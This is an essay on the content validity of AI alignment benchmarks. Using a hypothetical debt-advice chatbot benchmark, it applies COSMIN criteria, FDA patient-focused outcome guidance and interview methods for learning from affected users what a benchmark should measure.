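# Content validity of AI alignment benchmarks: asking affected users what should be measured

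## What alignment benchmarks claim to measure, and what content validity requires

AI alignment is the field that works on making AI systems do what people want without causing harm. Researchers and the companies that build these systems compare them using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score stands for a stated quality such as harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness. Developers and researchers usually decide what a benchmark contains. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they design questionnaires about pain, fatigue and other things that only the patient can feel, and they begin by consulting patients about what to include. Both benchmarks and questionnaires need content validity, which is the degree to which a measure's content reflects what its makers want to measure.

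### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a team uses ordinary methods to build a benchmark of chatbot advice to people in problem debt, and publishes the scores as "helpfulness to people in debt". That is the quality the team claims to measure. The benchmark's 200 test cases, called items, are messages of the kind a person in debt might send. In one item, the writer is two months behind on the rent, owes £3,000 on two credit cards, has £400 left until payday and gets daily calls from a collector about the cards. The writer asks whom to pay first.

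The scoring rule is a rubric, a set of written criteria that a human grader or a second AI system applies to the chatbot's reply. A reply earns two points if it puts the rent first and explains the risk of eviction. It earns one point each for mentioning free debt advice, not suggesting new borrowing, and being courteous. The benchmark score is the average share of available points earned over all 200 items.

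A chatbot could earn all five points with a correct and courteous eleven-step plan that a frightened reader gives up on at step two. That may matter a great deal to people in debt, or most of them may prefer the full plan, but nobody on the team asked them. The published score, say 84%, would be the same either way, so anyone who reads it as a measure of helpfulness is relying on the team's guess about what helpfulness consists of.

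### Construct validity, and the place of content within it

Helpfulness is a construct, an abstract quality that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

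*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in LLM evaluation, distinguishes content validity, which concerns whether the tasks cover the domain, from several other kinds of validity evidence. Convergent evidence shows that scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that they diverge from measures of different constructs. Predictive evidence shows that scores predict later behaviour, including behaviour after release.

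Fields define construct validity differently. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), listed it separately from content validity and used it to mean only that scores relate to other measures in ways predicted beforehand. The choice of labels matters little, because under either definition someone still has to show that the measure contains the right things.

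Content validity is fairly easy to judge for a school exam because the syllabus determines what belongs. In *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*, Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues (2018) recall the psychologist Samuel Messick's account, in which every question should relate to an objective of the course and every part of the course should have at least one question. Depression and helpfulness have no syllabus to determine what a measure of them should cover.

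### COSMIN's three facets and ten criteria

COSMIN (consensus-based standards for the selection of health measurement instruments) is an initiative that sets out how to judge health questionnaires. Its criteria for content validity come from a 2018 Delphi study in which Terwee and colleagues put their proposals to 159 experts from 21 countries. In a Delphi study, panel members vote in rounds and see the earlier votes and arguments before they vote again. A proposal passed when at least 67% agreed.

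The criteria apply to patient-reported outcome measures, the questionnaires through which patients themselves report how they feel or function. They fall under three facets.

| Facet | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 1. The items bear on the construct. 2. They apply to the target population. 3. They suit the context of use, meaning the setting and the decision that the score will serve. 4. The response options are appropriate. 5. So is the recall period, the stretch of time that the patient has to think back over. |
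| Comprehensiveness | 6. No key concept is missing. |
| Comprehensibility | 7. Patients understand the instructions as intended. 8. They understand the items and response options as intended. 9. The wording of the items is appropriate. 10. The response options match the question. |

Reviewers rate each criterion as sufficient, insufficient or indeterminate. Under the current standards, set out in Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee's (2024) *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, content validity is sufficient only when all three facets hold, and insufficient when any one fails. Some criteria have numerical thresholds. Chambers, Lahuerta-Martín and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing content validity* that, for a study reporting how a questionnaire was developed, the first criterion is whether 85% of the items refer to the construct.

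Comprehensiveness has a single criterion and is probably the hardest to judge. As Terwee and colleagues note, patients who are asked what is missing will typically think of something. It is then unclear whether they have named a key aspect of the construct, a variation on an existing item, or part of a different construct. Even a large set of items may not be comprehensive. The Delphi panel had agreed to waive comprehensiveness for large item banks, which are pools of questions from which shorter questionnaires can be drawn, but the steering committee overruled the panel after a pilot test because it held that a bank too should cover patients' concerns. This is relevant to AI benchmarks, many of which contain hundreds or thousands of items, and to shortened versions of them. According to Chambers and colleagues, evidence for the relevance and comprehensibility of an item bank can carry over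 to a short form, but evidence for its comprehensiveness cannot, because items have been removed.

Most of the ten criteria apply fairly easily to the debt benchmark. The recall period does not apply, because the chatbot is not reporting symptoms from the past week. Comprehensibility is more complicated because a patient both reads and answers the questionnaire, whereas in the benchmark a chatbot answers the items, a grader applies the rubric, and the person in debt does neither.

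### Two ways for content to fail

A measure can leave out part of its construct. In personal health informatics, people collect data about their own health and try to use it. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) found that existing benchmarks concentrate on data analysis and omit important capabilities from the stages before and after it. A high score on them does not show whether a system is useful at those stages. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which deals with psychological tests given to LLMs, describes a much cruder omission, in which studies use one moral dilemma to represent all of ethical reasoning.

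A measure can also score something unrelated to the construct. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when human or LLM judges choose the better of two answers, both tend to favour answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. A ranking built on such choices partly measures presentation. The fault there may lie with the judges, but it can also lie in a benchmark's content. If the debt benchmark's rubric gave a point for citing a source without requiring the source to exist, even a perfectly careful grader would reward fake references.

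Fixing one flaw in a test can introduce another. A model given too little instruction may calculate expected values when the researcher wanted to observe its attitude to risk. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that if the researcher spells out the task, the test may end up measuring how well the model follows instructions.

Omissions are more troublesome than irrelevant items because they are harder to see. A careful reader of the debt benchmark has a fair chance of spotting an item that does not belong, but nothing on the page shows where an item is missing. A team that did not think of a concern when it wrote the items is poorly placed to notice its absence later, so someone else has to supply it.

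### How medicine came to ask patients

Psychological testing has generally relied on experts to judge content validity. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), a study of personality tests, still describes it as established by expert judgement. Medicine took a different approach, in good part because of regulations on what companies may print on drug labels.

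The FDA circulated a draft of *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* in 2006 and issued the final version in December 2009. It dealt with companies that wanted to use a questionnaire as evidence for a label claim that a product improves how patients feel or function. The FDA reasoned that such a questionnaire is meant to capture the patient's experience, so it is not credible without evidence from the patients concerned. The items had to cover what those patients considered important, and even the label's wording for the concept was to come from patient input. Nobody could assume that an older questionnaire's content was valid if patients had taken no part in developing it. Evidence of improved symptoms would support a claim about those symptoms, but not about the patient's general ability to function. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that checks only whether debt advice is legally correct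 would not support a claim about helpfulness.

None of this was binding, because "should" in an FDA guidance means that the agency recommends something. But the FDA also reviews the evidence behind the label, and it told companies they could expect questions about content validity if they had not documented patient input. For a company paying for a trial, that warning may have been little different from a requirement.

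COSMIN's Delphi questionnaires originally called clinicians and researchers "experts". The steering committee changed the term to "professionals" because it considers patients the primary experts on patient-reported outcome measures. It also deleted a set of standards for asking professionals whether a questionnaire is comprehensible, because it thought patients should judge that.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress directed FDA to write guidance on bringing patients' experience into drug development. FDA published the third of the four resulting documents, on choosing and building measures, as a draft in June 2022 and in final form as *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) in October 2025. It covers patients' own reports, reports by clinicians and other observers, and performance tests. FDA asks companies for a reasoned case that a measure suits its purpose and describes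 eight components of such a case, though some measures may need fewer or more. The agency now treats "content validity" as a former name, following the 2014 educational and psychological testing standards, which define validity as one concept with several sources of evidence. It still requires a measure to capture all the important parts of the concept being measured.

The new text is more precise about when patients' input counts. FDA considers their input on the items important when the concept is close to their daily experience of the disease. When the concept is further from that experience, clinicians, physiologists or psychologists may be needed to judge the content. Applied to the debt benchmark, this would give people in debt the main say on whether they could act on the advice, and much less say on whether it states the law correctly.

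Medicine does not consistently meet its own standard. Mokkink and colleagues cite a review in which only 27% of 54 diabetes-specific questionnaires had sufficient content validity. Chambers and colleagues add that many articles on developing questionnaires report content validity poorly or leave it out.

### Why statistics on the scores cannot settle the matter

Interviews are slow, and a benchmark produces scores in abundance, so it is tempting to look for proof of good content in the scores. A common statistic for questionnaires is Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the items correlate more strongly with one another. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation of r,

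α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Suppose a version of the debt benchmark has 40 items, all about legal accuracy, and the item scores have an average correlation of 0.2 across a range of chatbots. Alpha is then 8 / 8.8, or about 0.91, which is above COSMIN's threshold of 0.70. If people in debt care most about something that none of the 40 items covers, alpha is still 0.91. The missing items have no scores, so no calculation on the scores can show that they are missing.

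Other statistics have the same limit. Getting the same result on a repeated test shows that the score is stable, but *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a benchmark can be stable while consistently covering too little of its construct. Close agreement between graders shows that the rubric is clear enough to apply, but it could still reward the wrong things.

Agreement between benchmarks is better evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of mathematical reasoning tests such as MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should converge if they measure the same ability. But if several teams with similar backgrounds have overlooked the same concern, the omission will make their benchmarks agree more.

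The statistics are still useful because they can expose an item that doesn't fit with the rest and may measure something else. Some researchers count such analysis as part of content validity. Terwee and colleagues consider it essential but place it after the assessment of content. The FDA recommended the same order in 2009 and warned that good results on other properties would not fix a problem with content.

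A more promising check would be to follow users up, for example by recording whether their arrears fell in the months after they got the advice. If chatbots with high scores did no better than the others, the team would have good reason to suspect the benchmark, but would not know what it was missing. Choosing arrears as the outcome, rather than sleep or being able to answer the phone again, is also a decision about content that needs justifying.

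### Attempts to carry the standard over to AI

AI researchers have begun to borrow from measurement theory. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) offers a checklist for construct validity based on a review of 445 benchmarks. Some papers also cite health research. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) cites nursing research on the content validity index, which is the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a paper on retrieving evidence about benchmark validity, cites a method for improving the content of health questionnaires. No published work appears to apply COSMIN's criteria or the FDA's guidance on outcome measures to an AI benchmark.

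The nearest attempts rely on experts. *Development of a Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots (CES-LCC)* used two Delphi rounds with experts to settle the scale's items. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a scale for rating LLM-written summaries of medical records. Its panel started from an existing scale for physicians' notes and added attributes for the known weaknesses of LLMs, including a check for stigmatising language. One item requires a summary to cover all pertinent patient issues. Clinicians read these summaries, so a panel with clinical experience can reasonably speak for the users. The patients described in the summaries do not use the system, but they might have their own view of which issues are pertinent and which words stigmatise.

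## Stating what is measured, for whom, and who reports it

A clinician on a panel can speak for users on some matters but not others, and the team must say exactly what its measure is for before anyone can tell which. The FDA asks companies to put this in writing. Its October 2025 guidance describes a series of definitions, from something patients care about to the number a statistician analyses. A benchmark team could write the same series of definitions for an AI system.

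### FDA's chain of definitions

The chain begins with a meaningful aspect of health, a part of how patients feel or function in daily life that is important to them. It can be as narrow as the intensity of nausea or as broad as everything a person does with their legs. The company has to report or cite evidence from patients or their carers that it matters to patients.

The concept of interest is the specific thing that the measure assesses. It can be the same as the meaningful aspect, as with nausea, or only part of it, as with leg function. The six-minute walk test records how far a patient can walk, so it covers walking capacity but not getting up from a chair. The FDA accepts a measure of one part if the company explains how that part helps to understand the whole.

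The context of use covers who the patients are, how the trial will use the scores, and who completes the measure, where and how. FDA judges a measure only within its stated context, and changing the context can mean that the trial has to measure a different concept. For example, teenagers can rate their own pain, but a trial in children aged two or under has to measure pain behaviour that an adult can see, because children that young cannot rate their own.

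A score is the number a measure produces under its scoring rules. An endpoint is the variable the trial analyses, and the score is only one part of it. With a daily symptom diary, a company might analyse each patient's average score over the seven days before the week-12 visit, or the worst score from those days.

The difference between score and endpoint matters for benchmarks too. Suppose one chatbot earns four of the five points on each of the 200 debt messages, while another earns all five on 160 messages and none on the other 40. Both average 80%, so a published average would not show that someone who sends one of those 40 messages would be much worse off with the second chatbot.

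### The eight-part rationale

Once the company has specified the concept and the context, it has to make the eight-part case that the scores reflect the concept. The right-hand column below lists each part as a question for the team behind the debt benchmark.

| FDA's component | Question for the debt benchmark |
|---|---|
| A. This type of assessment suits the concept. | Why should people in debt, debt advisers or an automated test judge this quality? |
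| B. The measure captures all the important parts of the concept. | What do people in debt care about that no item covers? |
| C. Staff administer the measure appropriately. | Did every chatbot get the same messages under the same settings? |
| D. Respondents understand the instructions and items as intended. | Do graders read the rubric as its writers meant it? |
| E. The scoring method suits the concept. | Why is putting the rent first worth two points and courtesy one? |
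| F. Other processes or concepts do not overly influence the scores. | Does a longer reply earn more points for the same advice? |
| G. Measurement error does not overly influence the scores. | Does the score stay much the same if the chatbot answers again or another grader marks it? |
| H. The scores correspond to the meaningful aspect of health. | Do people cope better with their debts after high-scoring replies? |

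Component E involves choosing between two models, and benchmark teams can easily make this choice without noticing. In what FDA calls a reflective model, a single underlying condition causes all the responses, so the answers should correlate. Weak legs, for example, make it harder both to climb stairs and to walk a block. In a composite model, the items together define the concept, as washing, dressing and eating make up basic daily living. These items need not correlate, but the company has to justify which ones it chose and how it weighted them. Evidence that patients consider the activities equally important could support equal weights.

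The debt rubric fits the composite model because a chatbot can advise paying the rent first and still be rude. The team therefore has to find out whether people in debt think the advice about rent matters twice as much as courtesy.

The more uncertain a component is, the more evidence FDA expects for it. Under FDA's *Public Meeting Discussion Documents* (2025), a draft template issued for comment in September 2025, a company may not need to argue component A at length unless it uses several types of assessment for the same aspect of health. For component B, the template lists interview guides, coding dictionaries, transcripts and a matrix that traces each item from its origin to its final wording or deletion. An outsider could use such a matrix to check whether a concern that patients raised was dropped, and who dropped it.

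### The scheme that AI researchers have borrowed

AI researchers have arrived at a similar chain by way of political science, where scholars have long had to measure things like democracy while disagreeing about what the word means. Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2002) is the usual starting point. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt its four levels to generative AI:

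- The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which says how the concept shows itself in things that someone can observe.
- The measurement instruments are the tools that apply the definition, such as guidelines for annotators, automatic classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the resulting values.

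Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups and a general definition, then search the literature on language and prejudice for recognisable patterns, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. Each indicator is the number of times one pattern occurs in a chatbot's output, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. They decide who or what will do the counting only after these steps.

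The separation lets people with no technical training challenge the definition, when they would struggle to challenge a classifier. Members of the groups might object, for instance, that the list omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, have since put one such definition to workshop participants.

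According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation counts as one. The debt benchmark's developers made the same jump from "helpfulness" to 200 messages and a rubric.

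The two schemes match in their middle steps. A concept of interest has much the same role as a systematized concept, a questionnaire with its scoring rules is an instrument, and a score is a measurement. In both schemes, defining the concept comes before building the instrument.

Wallach and colleagues' framework, though, starts from a background concept, which is a set of meanings that nobody has to show matters to anyone. A team could systematize the politeness of debt advice flawlessly even if people in debt cared nothing for politeness. Wallach and colleagues think consulting people with relevant experience is probably a good idea, especially when the stakes are high, but they say researchers can use the framework without doing so. A company that follows FDA's guidance, however, has to produce evidence from patients or carers before it gets to the concept of interest.

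FDA also includes the population in the context of use. Wallach and colleagues agree that validity depends on context and that the population and sampling help determine what a measurement means. But they leave population and sampling out of the four levels, because social scientists often start with a dataset that somebody has already chosen. The omission is more serious for benchmark teams, who usually write or collect their own items.

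FDA's scheme continues past measurement to the endpoint and the decision based on it, while the social-science scheme stops at the measurement. Wallach and colleagues partly make up for this with a list of seven kinds of validity evidence, citing earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach. One of the seven, consequential validity, concerns the effects of measuring. For example, a developer that suppressed all text flagged as demeaning might also suppress replies to members of a group who had asked for help writing about their own lives. None of FDA's eight components covers that kind of harm.

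Sources within the social-science tradition also differ on whether content validity covers objections to a definition. *Measurement Validity* sharply separates disputes about a concept from questions of measurement. Under that separation, a person in debt who objects to the team's definition of helpfulness is not challenging the benchmark's validity. Wallach and colleagues extend content validity to cover this objection by asking whether the systematized concept reflects the most salient aspects of the background concept. Their version is more useful here because affected users are most likely to complain that the definition leaves something out.

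### Four kinds of assessment and their counterparts in AI

Component A concerns the source of the information. FDA recognises four types of clinical assessment, and each has a rough counterpart for AI systems.

Patient-reported outcomes suit feelings, such as pain and itch, and the patient's daily activities. The AI counterpart is a user's report of whether they understood a reply and felt able to act on it. Another person may read the questions aloud or mark the form for a patient who cannot, and FDA still counts the result as the patient's own report.

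Observer-reported outcomes come from a parent, carer or other person who sees the patient in everyday life and records signs or behaviour, such as seizures, without medical judgement. For AI systems the observers would be bystanders. For example, the partner of someone in debt could record whether that person opened the landlord's letter or rang the card company in the week after using the chatbot. The partner may also be an affected non-user, because they could lose the same home. If they report their own fear of eviction, that would be a self-report about a different concept.

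Clinician-reported outcomes depend on professional judgement, as when a dermatologist rates the severity of psoriasis. The equivalent in AI evaluation is a domain expert's judgement, as when a debt adviser checks what a reply says about eviction rules. Rubrics written by experts belong to this type.

Involving experts does not guarantee good criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* describes mental health safety tests that the organisation built with clinical researchers, drawing on frameworks from bodies including the World Health Organization and Samaritans. It concludes that such tests, which aim to reduce harm, may select against the replies a skilled practitioner would give.

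Performance outcomes come from standardised tasks, such as walking for six minutes or recalling a list of words. Automated tests of AI systems look most like this type, since the system carries out fixed tasks and a rule converts its output into a score. But the person who takes the walking test is also the person the drug is supposed to help, whereas in the debt benchmark the chatbot performs the task and its advice affects someone else.

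The FDA warns that a patient's performance in a standardised setting may reveal little about how they function outside it. It says that in many cases the company should add a report from a patient, observer or clinician to find out whether a change in performance is meaningful. A chatbot's score is further removed from a tenant's life than a walk down a hospital corridor is from a walk down the patient's own street, so the case for adding users' reports is stronger for benchmarks than for walking tests.

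### Whether raters and model judges are proxies

The FDA discourages a fifth source, the proxy report, in which someone reports on the patient's experience as if they were the patient. Only the patient can feel how intense an itch is, for example, so anyone else has to infer it. The FDA considers such reports unreliable and generally inappropriate.

Whether someone reports as an observer or a proxy depends on the question. A parent is an observer when saying how often a child held their stomach in the last hour, but a proxy when rating how severe the child's pain was. When patients cannot report for themselves, FDA recommends measuring behaviour that others can see, such as scratching instead of itch. A company that does this is no longer measuring the symptom itself, so it has to show that the behaviour tracks the symptom.

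AI developers and researchers often pay people to rate replies. Whether those raters are proxies also depends on what they are asked:

- *Does the reply mention free debt advice?* This is an observation, and any careful reader can make it.
- *Does the reply state the eviction rules correctly?* This calls for professional judgement, and an untrained rater can only guess.
- *Which reply do you prefer?* The rater reports their own preference. It is a genuine self-report, but it comes from the wrong population unless the rater is in debt.
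- *How helpful would someone in debt find this reply?* This asks for a proxy report.

One rater may answer all four questions in a single session. If the team then adds up the answers, the total combines four kinds of evidence that deserve very different weight.

Many teams now use a model judge, an AI system that grades other systems' replies. The same sorting applies to model judges, except that the third question makes little sense for them because a model doesn't pay rent. A model's answer to the fourth question is best treated as a prediction of what people in debt would say.

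There is a reasonable case against applying FDA's rule strictly here, because a model judge's predictions can be checked against ratings from people in debt. If the two agreed closely across several hundred people, a team could use the judge cheaply on thousands of further replies. A researcher who asks parents about a one-year-old's pain has no such check, because the child cannot say whether the parent is right. Since a benchmark team can test its proxy, it also has less excuse for relying on an untested one.

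### The same replies, judged with and without the user's circumstances

One experiment gives an idea of how much the stated population can affect a score. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and personal finance advice from three leading models of the time and had the same replies graded twice, first for a generic user and then with a profile of a particular user. The grader was a model, OpenAI's o3, and no person took part in the ratings.

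The researchers covered eight themes, from debt management to caring for a relative, with six questions on each. They based the questions on about 2,700 Reddit posts, which language models sorted and turned into short general questions without personal details. They recruited people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to write profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile described the client by 14 factors, including income, debt, health and family situation. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme, 72 in all.

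For each reply, the judge estimated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how good the safeguards were, then gave an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The mean scores were as follows.

| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
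| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For highly vulnerable users, the score fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points, roughly from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both topics.

Part of that fall may come from the instructions. When the judge had a user's profile, it was allowed to lower the score under the scoring rules by one point for highly vulnerable users and raise it by one point for users with strong resources. The gains for low-vulnerability users, at most about 0.7 points, are within that allowance, but the losses for highly vulnerable users exceed it by about a point. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's ratings with those of human experts, and they advise caution about the exact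 sizes. The direction seems more reliable because it was the same in all six comparisons.

In the previous section's terms, the judge acted as a professional who assesses risk, without evidence that it could do the job. Parts of its task, such as deciding whether a user with little education could carry out the advice, were closer to a proxy report.

In one published case, James, an invented gig worker, earns $18,000 a year, has no savings and owes $3,500 on high-interest credit cards. He asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The reply tells him to put the money in a savings account while he thinks. Kempermann and colleagues call this harmful, because his cards cost him over 20% a year and savings earn about 4%. They also think that terms such as "T-bills" and "CD ladders" might paralyse him. However, the second step of the reply is to pay off any debt that costs more than about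 7 or 8%. The advice is fairly good if James reads that far and follows it. People like him are the ones to ask whether they would do so, but they were not asked in the experiment.

A second experiment tested whether users could close the gap by saying more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4, but the gradings with and without the profile still differed by about one point. For Claude Sonnet 4's financial advice to these users, the gap shrank from 1.74 points to 0.89.

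*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, by In, Kim and colleagues, likewise criticizes existing benchmarks for relying on general safety standards and overlooking user-specific ones. If a benchmark doesn't state its population, readers cannot tell which users its scores apply to.

### Setting up the debt benchmark

"Debt" is too vague to describe a population. In the debt management theme, Kempermann and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to pay off debt or invest. One profile paired with that question has an income of $185,000 and $85,000 in savings. Someone two months behind on the rent doesn't face that choice, and advice that suits the first person may be useless to the second.

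The team behind the debt benchmark could replace its one-word claim with a fuller statement, in FDA's order.

| Part of the chain | Statement for the debt benchmark |
|---|---|
| Meaningful aspect of life | Keeping a home and essential services while dealing with debts |
| Concept of interest | How far a person can tell from the chatbot's first reply what to do next, and do it |
| Population | Adults in England who have missed a payment on rent, a household bill or a loan in the past three months and cannot see how to catch up |
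| Use | A debt charity will choose one of several chatbots for its website, to answer people when its advisers are off duty |
| Reporter | People in that population |
| Score | Share of available rubric points, for each of the 200 messages |
| Endpoint | Difference between two chatbots in average score, overall and separately for users who are ill or have trouble reading |

The first two rows are guesses until the team has interviewed people in debt, who may say that something else matters most, such as making the collector's calls stop.

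The new concept is narrower than helpfulness, and it leaves out whether the advice is legally correct. A reply can be easy to follow and wrong, so the charity also needs debt advisers to score accuracy. Adding the two scores together would be a mistake, because a high score for clarity could then offset a legal error that causes someone to lose their home. Courtesy stays in the rubric only if people in debt say that a cold reply would stop them from acting.

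People who are ill or have trouble reading need separate results because, in the experiment with user profiles, the scores without a profile concealed the worst results. In the same study, ten professionals ranked the facts most relevant to safe advice on debt questions, and put family situation and health fourth and fifth, after income, debt and savings. When 100 regular users of language models were asked what they would probably mention, they put occupation and age in those two places. This suggests, though only weakly because the users were not necessarily in debt themselves, that realistic messages will often omit a health problem that affects what the sender can do. The team should give graders those circumstances even when the message leaves them out.

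People in debt cannot reasonably read every reply, because ten chatbots would produce 2,000 replies to the 200 messages and the charity would want new scores whenever a developer updated its system. They could report on a sample, while a grader marks the rest on features that anyone can observe, such as whether the first step is something the person can do today without spending money. FDA recommends the same kind of substitution when it tells companies to record scratching because they cannot measure itch. As those companies must justify their substitute, the team must show that the replies with high marks are the ones that people in debt say they could act on. Where the marks and the reports differ, the team should change the rubric.

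## Interviewing affected people to find out what matters

The debt team's definition of helpfulness is a guess until people in debt have had a chance to correct it. Outcome researchers get such corrections through concept elicitation: open-ended interviews or focus groups in which people describe in their own words what matters to them. In *Content Validity* (Patrick, Burke and colleagues, 2011), a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health outcomes research, describes the procedure in detail and divides it into five steps: determine the context of use, write a research protocol, conduct the interviews, analyse the transcripts, and document the work. Researchers often have to return to an earlier step when they learn something unexpected in the interviews.

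### Deciding whom to interview, and how

Besides defining the context of use, the researchers draft a conceptual framework, a diagram that breaks the concept into parts. Patrick and colleagues give an example that divides pain quality into deep pain and surface pain. The draft draws only on experts and the literature, so patients may not make that distinction, or may use quite different words. The debt team might start with "knowing what to pay first" and "knowing whom to contact", then find that people mostly talk about whether they could bear to read the reply.

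The protocol specifies who will take part. The sample should reflect the target population's range of severity, education and ethnicity. Time since diagnosis matters too, because newly diagnosed patients may notice things that long-term patients have got used to. Someone who missed a first payment last month probably differs in the same way from someone who has owed money for ten years. The debt team would also need people who tried a chatbot and gave up, and it won't find many of them by recruiting through the chatbot's website.

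Focus groups are cheaper per person, and participants can compare experiences and build on each other's remarks. But one assertive member can sway the whole group, and some people will not discuss a sensitive subject in front of strangers. FDA's February 2022 guidance on finding out what is important to patients notes that groups of five to ten are common, and suggests exploring a broad topic in groups before holding individual interviews for detail. Many people hide debt even from their families, so individual interviews are the safer choice for the debt team. Telephone interviews would save participants the fare, but FDA warns that people at home may have nowhere private to talk, and a participant whose partner doesn't know about the credit cards might say very little.

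### Asking without suggesting the answer

Interviewers work from a guide but do not read it out word for word. They let participants speak unprompted before asking follow-up questions, called probes, to draw out detail. For instance, once a participant mentions pain, the interviewer can ask how often it comes and how long it lasts.

The debt team could make three mistakes in wording its questions. The first is being too open. "Tell me about your condition" is so broad that the answers may be of little use. For a study of knee pain, Patrick and colleagues suggest asking how the knee felt in the last 24 hours, then at the start of the day and at bedtime. The second mistake is asking a leading question, such as "you experienced pain in your knee today?" The third is seeming judgemental. FDA warns about this, giving the example of asking patients why they are not treating their condition with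 medication.

| Question to avoid | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "Was it helpful that the chatbot told you to pay the rent first?" | It names the answer the team hopes for. | "What did you do after you read the reply?" |
| "Why didn't you ring a debt adviser?" | It sounds like a reproach. | "What did you consider when you were deciding whom to talk to?" |
| "Tell me about your debts." | It is too broad to lead to the chatbot's advice. | "Tell me about the last time you asked a chatbot about money you owed." |

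If the participant answers "I just closed it", a good probe repeats those words and asks an open question, such as "You closed it. What was going on at that point?" Asking instead whether the reply was too long puts the team's theory into the transcript. Tone and body language can also lead participants, who can tell from a nod or a frown which answers are welcome.

FDA lists several other ways to get specific answers. Participants can describe a typical day, recount their best or worst experience, list everything that bothers them, or rank the items on such a list. Asking about the worst experience is especially useful for a benchmark concerned with harm, since people asked for a general impression may never mention it. FDA also advises against abstract questions. Someone in debt has much more to say about a particular phone call than about a question like "What should an AI system value?"

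### From transcripts to a list of concerns

The analysts work from verbatim transcripts. They attach a code, a short label for a concept, to each relevant passage, and add each new code and its definition to a coding dictionary. If a participant says, "It gave me this huge list, and I felt sick and shut the laptop," an analyst might code this as "too much at once" and "stopped reading". Patrick and colleagues advise naming codes in the participants' own language as far as possible. A code such as "excessive cognitive load" would already be the researcher's interpretation.

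At least two people should do the coding. They compare their codes on one or two transcripts, settle their differences and revise the dictionary before continuing. Discussion typically brings agreement above 90%, but coders count as agreeing even if one writes "pain" and the other writes "pain with kneeling" for the same sentence. A benchmark team may need a stricter definition, because "worried about calls" and "worried about calls at work" could lead to different advice. Someone who fears losing a job first needs the collector to stop calling their workplace.

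Researchers can report how many people raised each concept, separating spontaneous mentions from those that came only after a probe. For example, 11 of 20 people in debt might bring up the collector's calls unprompted, and two more when asked. Only one might bring up courtesy unprompted, but 14 more might agree that it matters once the interviewer mentions it. A team that merged the two kinds of mention would rank courtesy above the calls, 15 to 13, even though most people will agree that politeness is good if someone asks them.

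Spontaneous mentions can also mislead, because people may leave out a concern that embarrasses them or seems too obvious to mention. The number of people who mention a concern, prompted or not, doesn't measure its importance, since only two people may raise a problem that made them lose their homes. The team needs to ask follow-up questions about consequences, or have participants rank their concerns, to learn which matter most.

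Documentation is the last step, although researchers have to do much of it along the way. Patrick and colleagues ask for the study protocol, interview guides, transcripts, item histories and evidence that the researchers did enough interviews. FDA's draft template also lists the guides, transcripts and item histories. A benchmark team could publish most of this, but before publishing transcripts about people's debts, it would have to remove names, account numbers and anything else that identifies them.

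### When to stop interviewing

Outcome researchers usually aim for saturation, the point in a series of interviews after which no new relevant concepts appear. Patrick and colleagues recommend checking for it after each set of five to eight transcripts. The FDA describes a similar method in which researchers compare each quarter of the planned interviews with all the earlier ones. If important concepts are still appearing at the end, the researchers may need to add interviews.

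An illustrative table from the task force tracks ten codes for breathing problems across 19 transcripts.

| Group of transcripts | Number of transcripts | New codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

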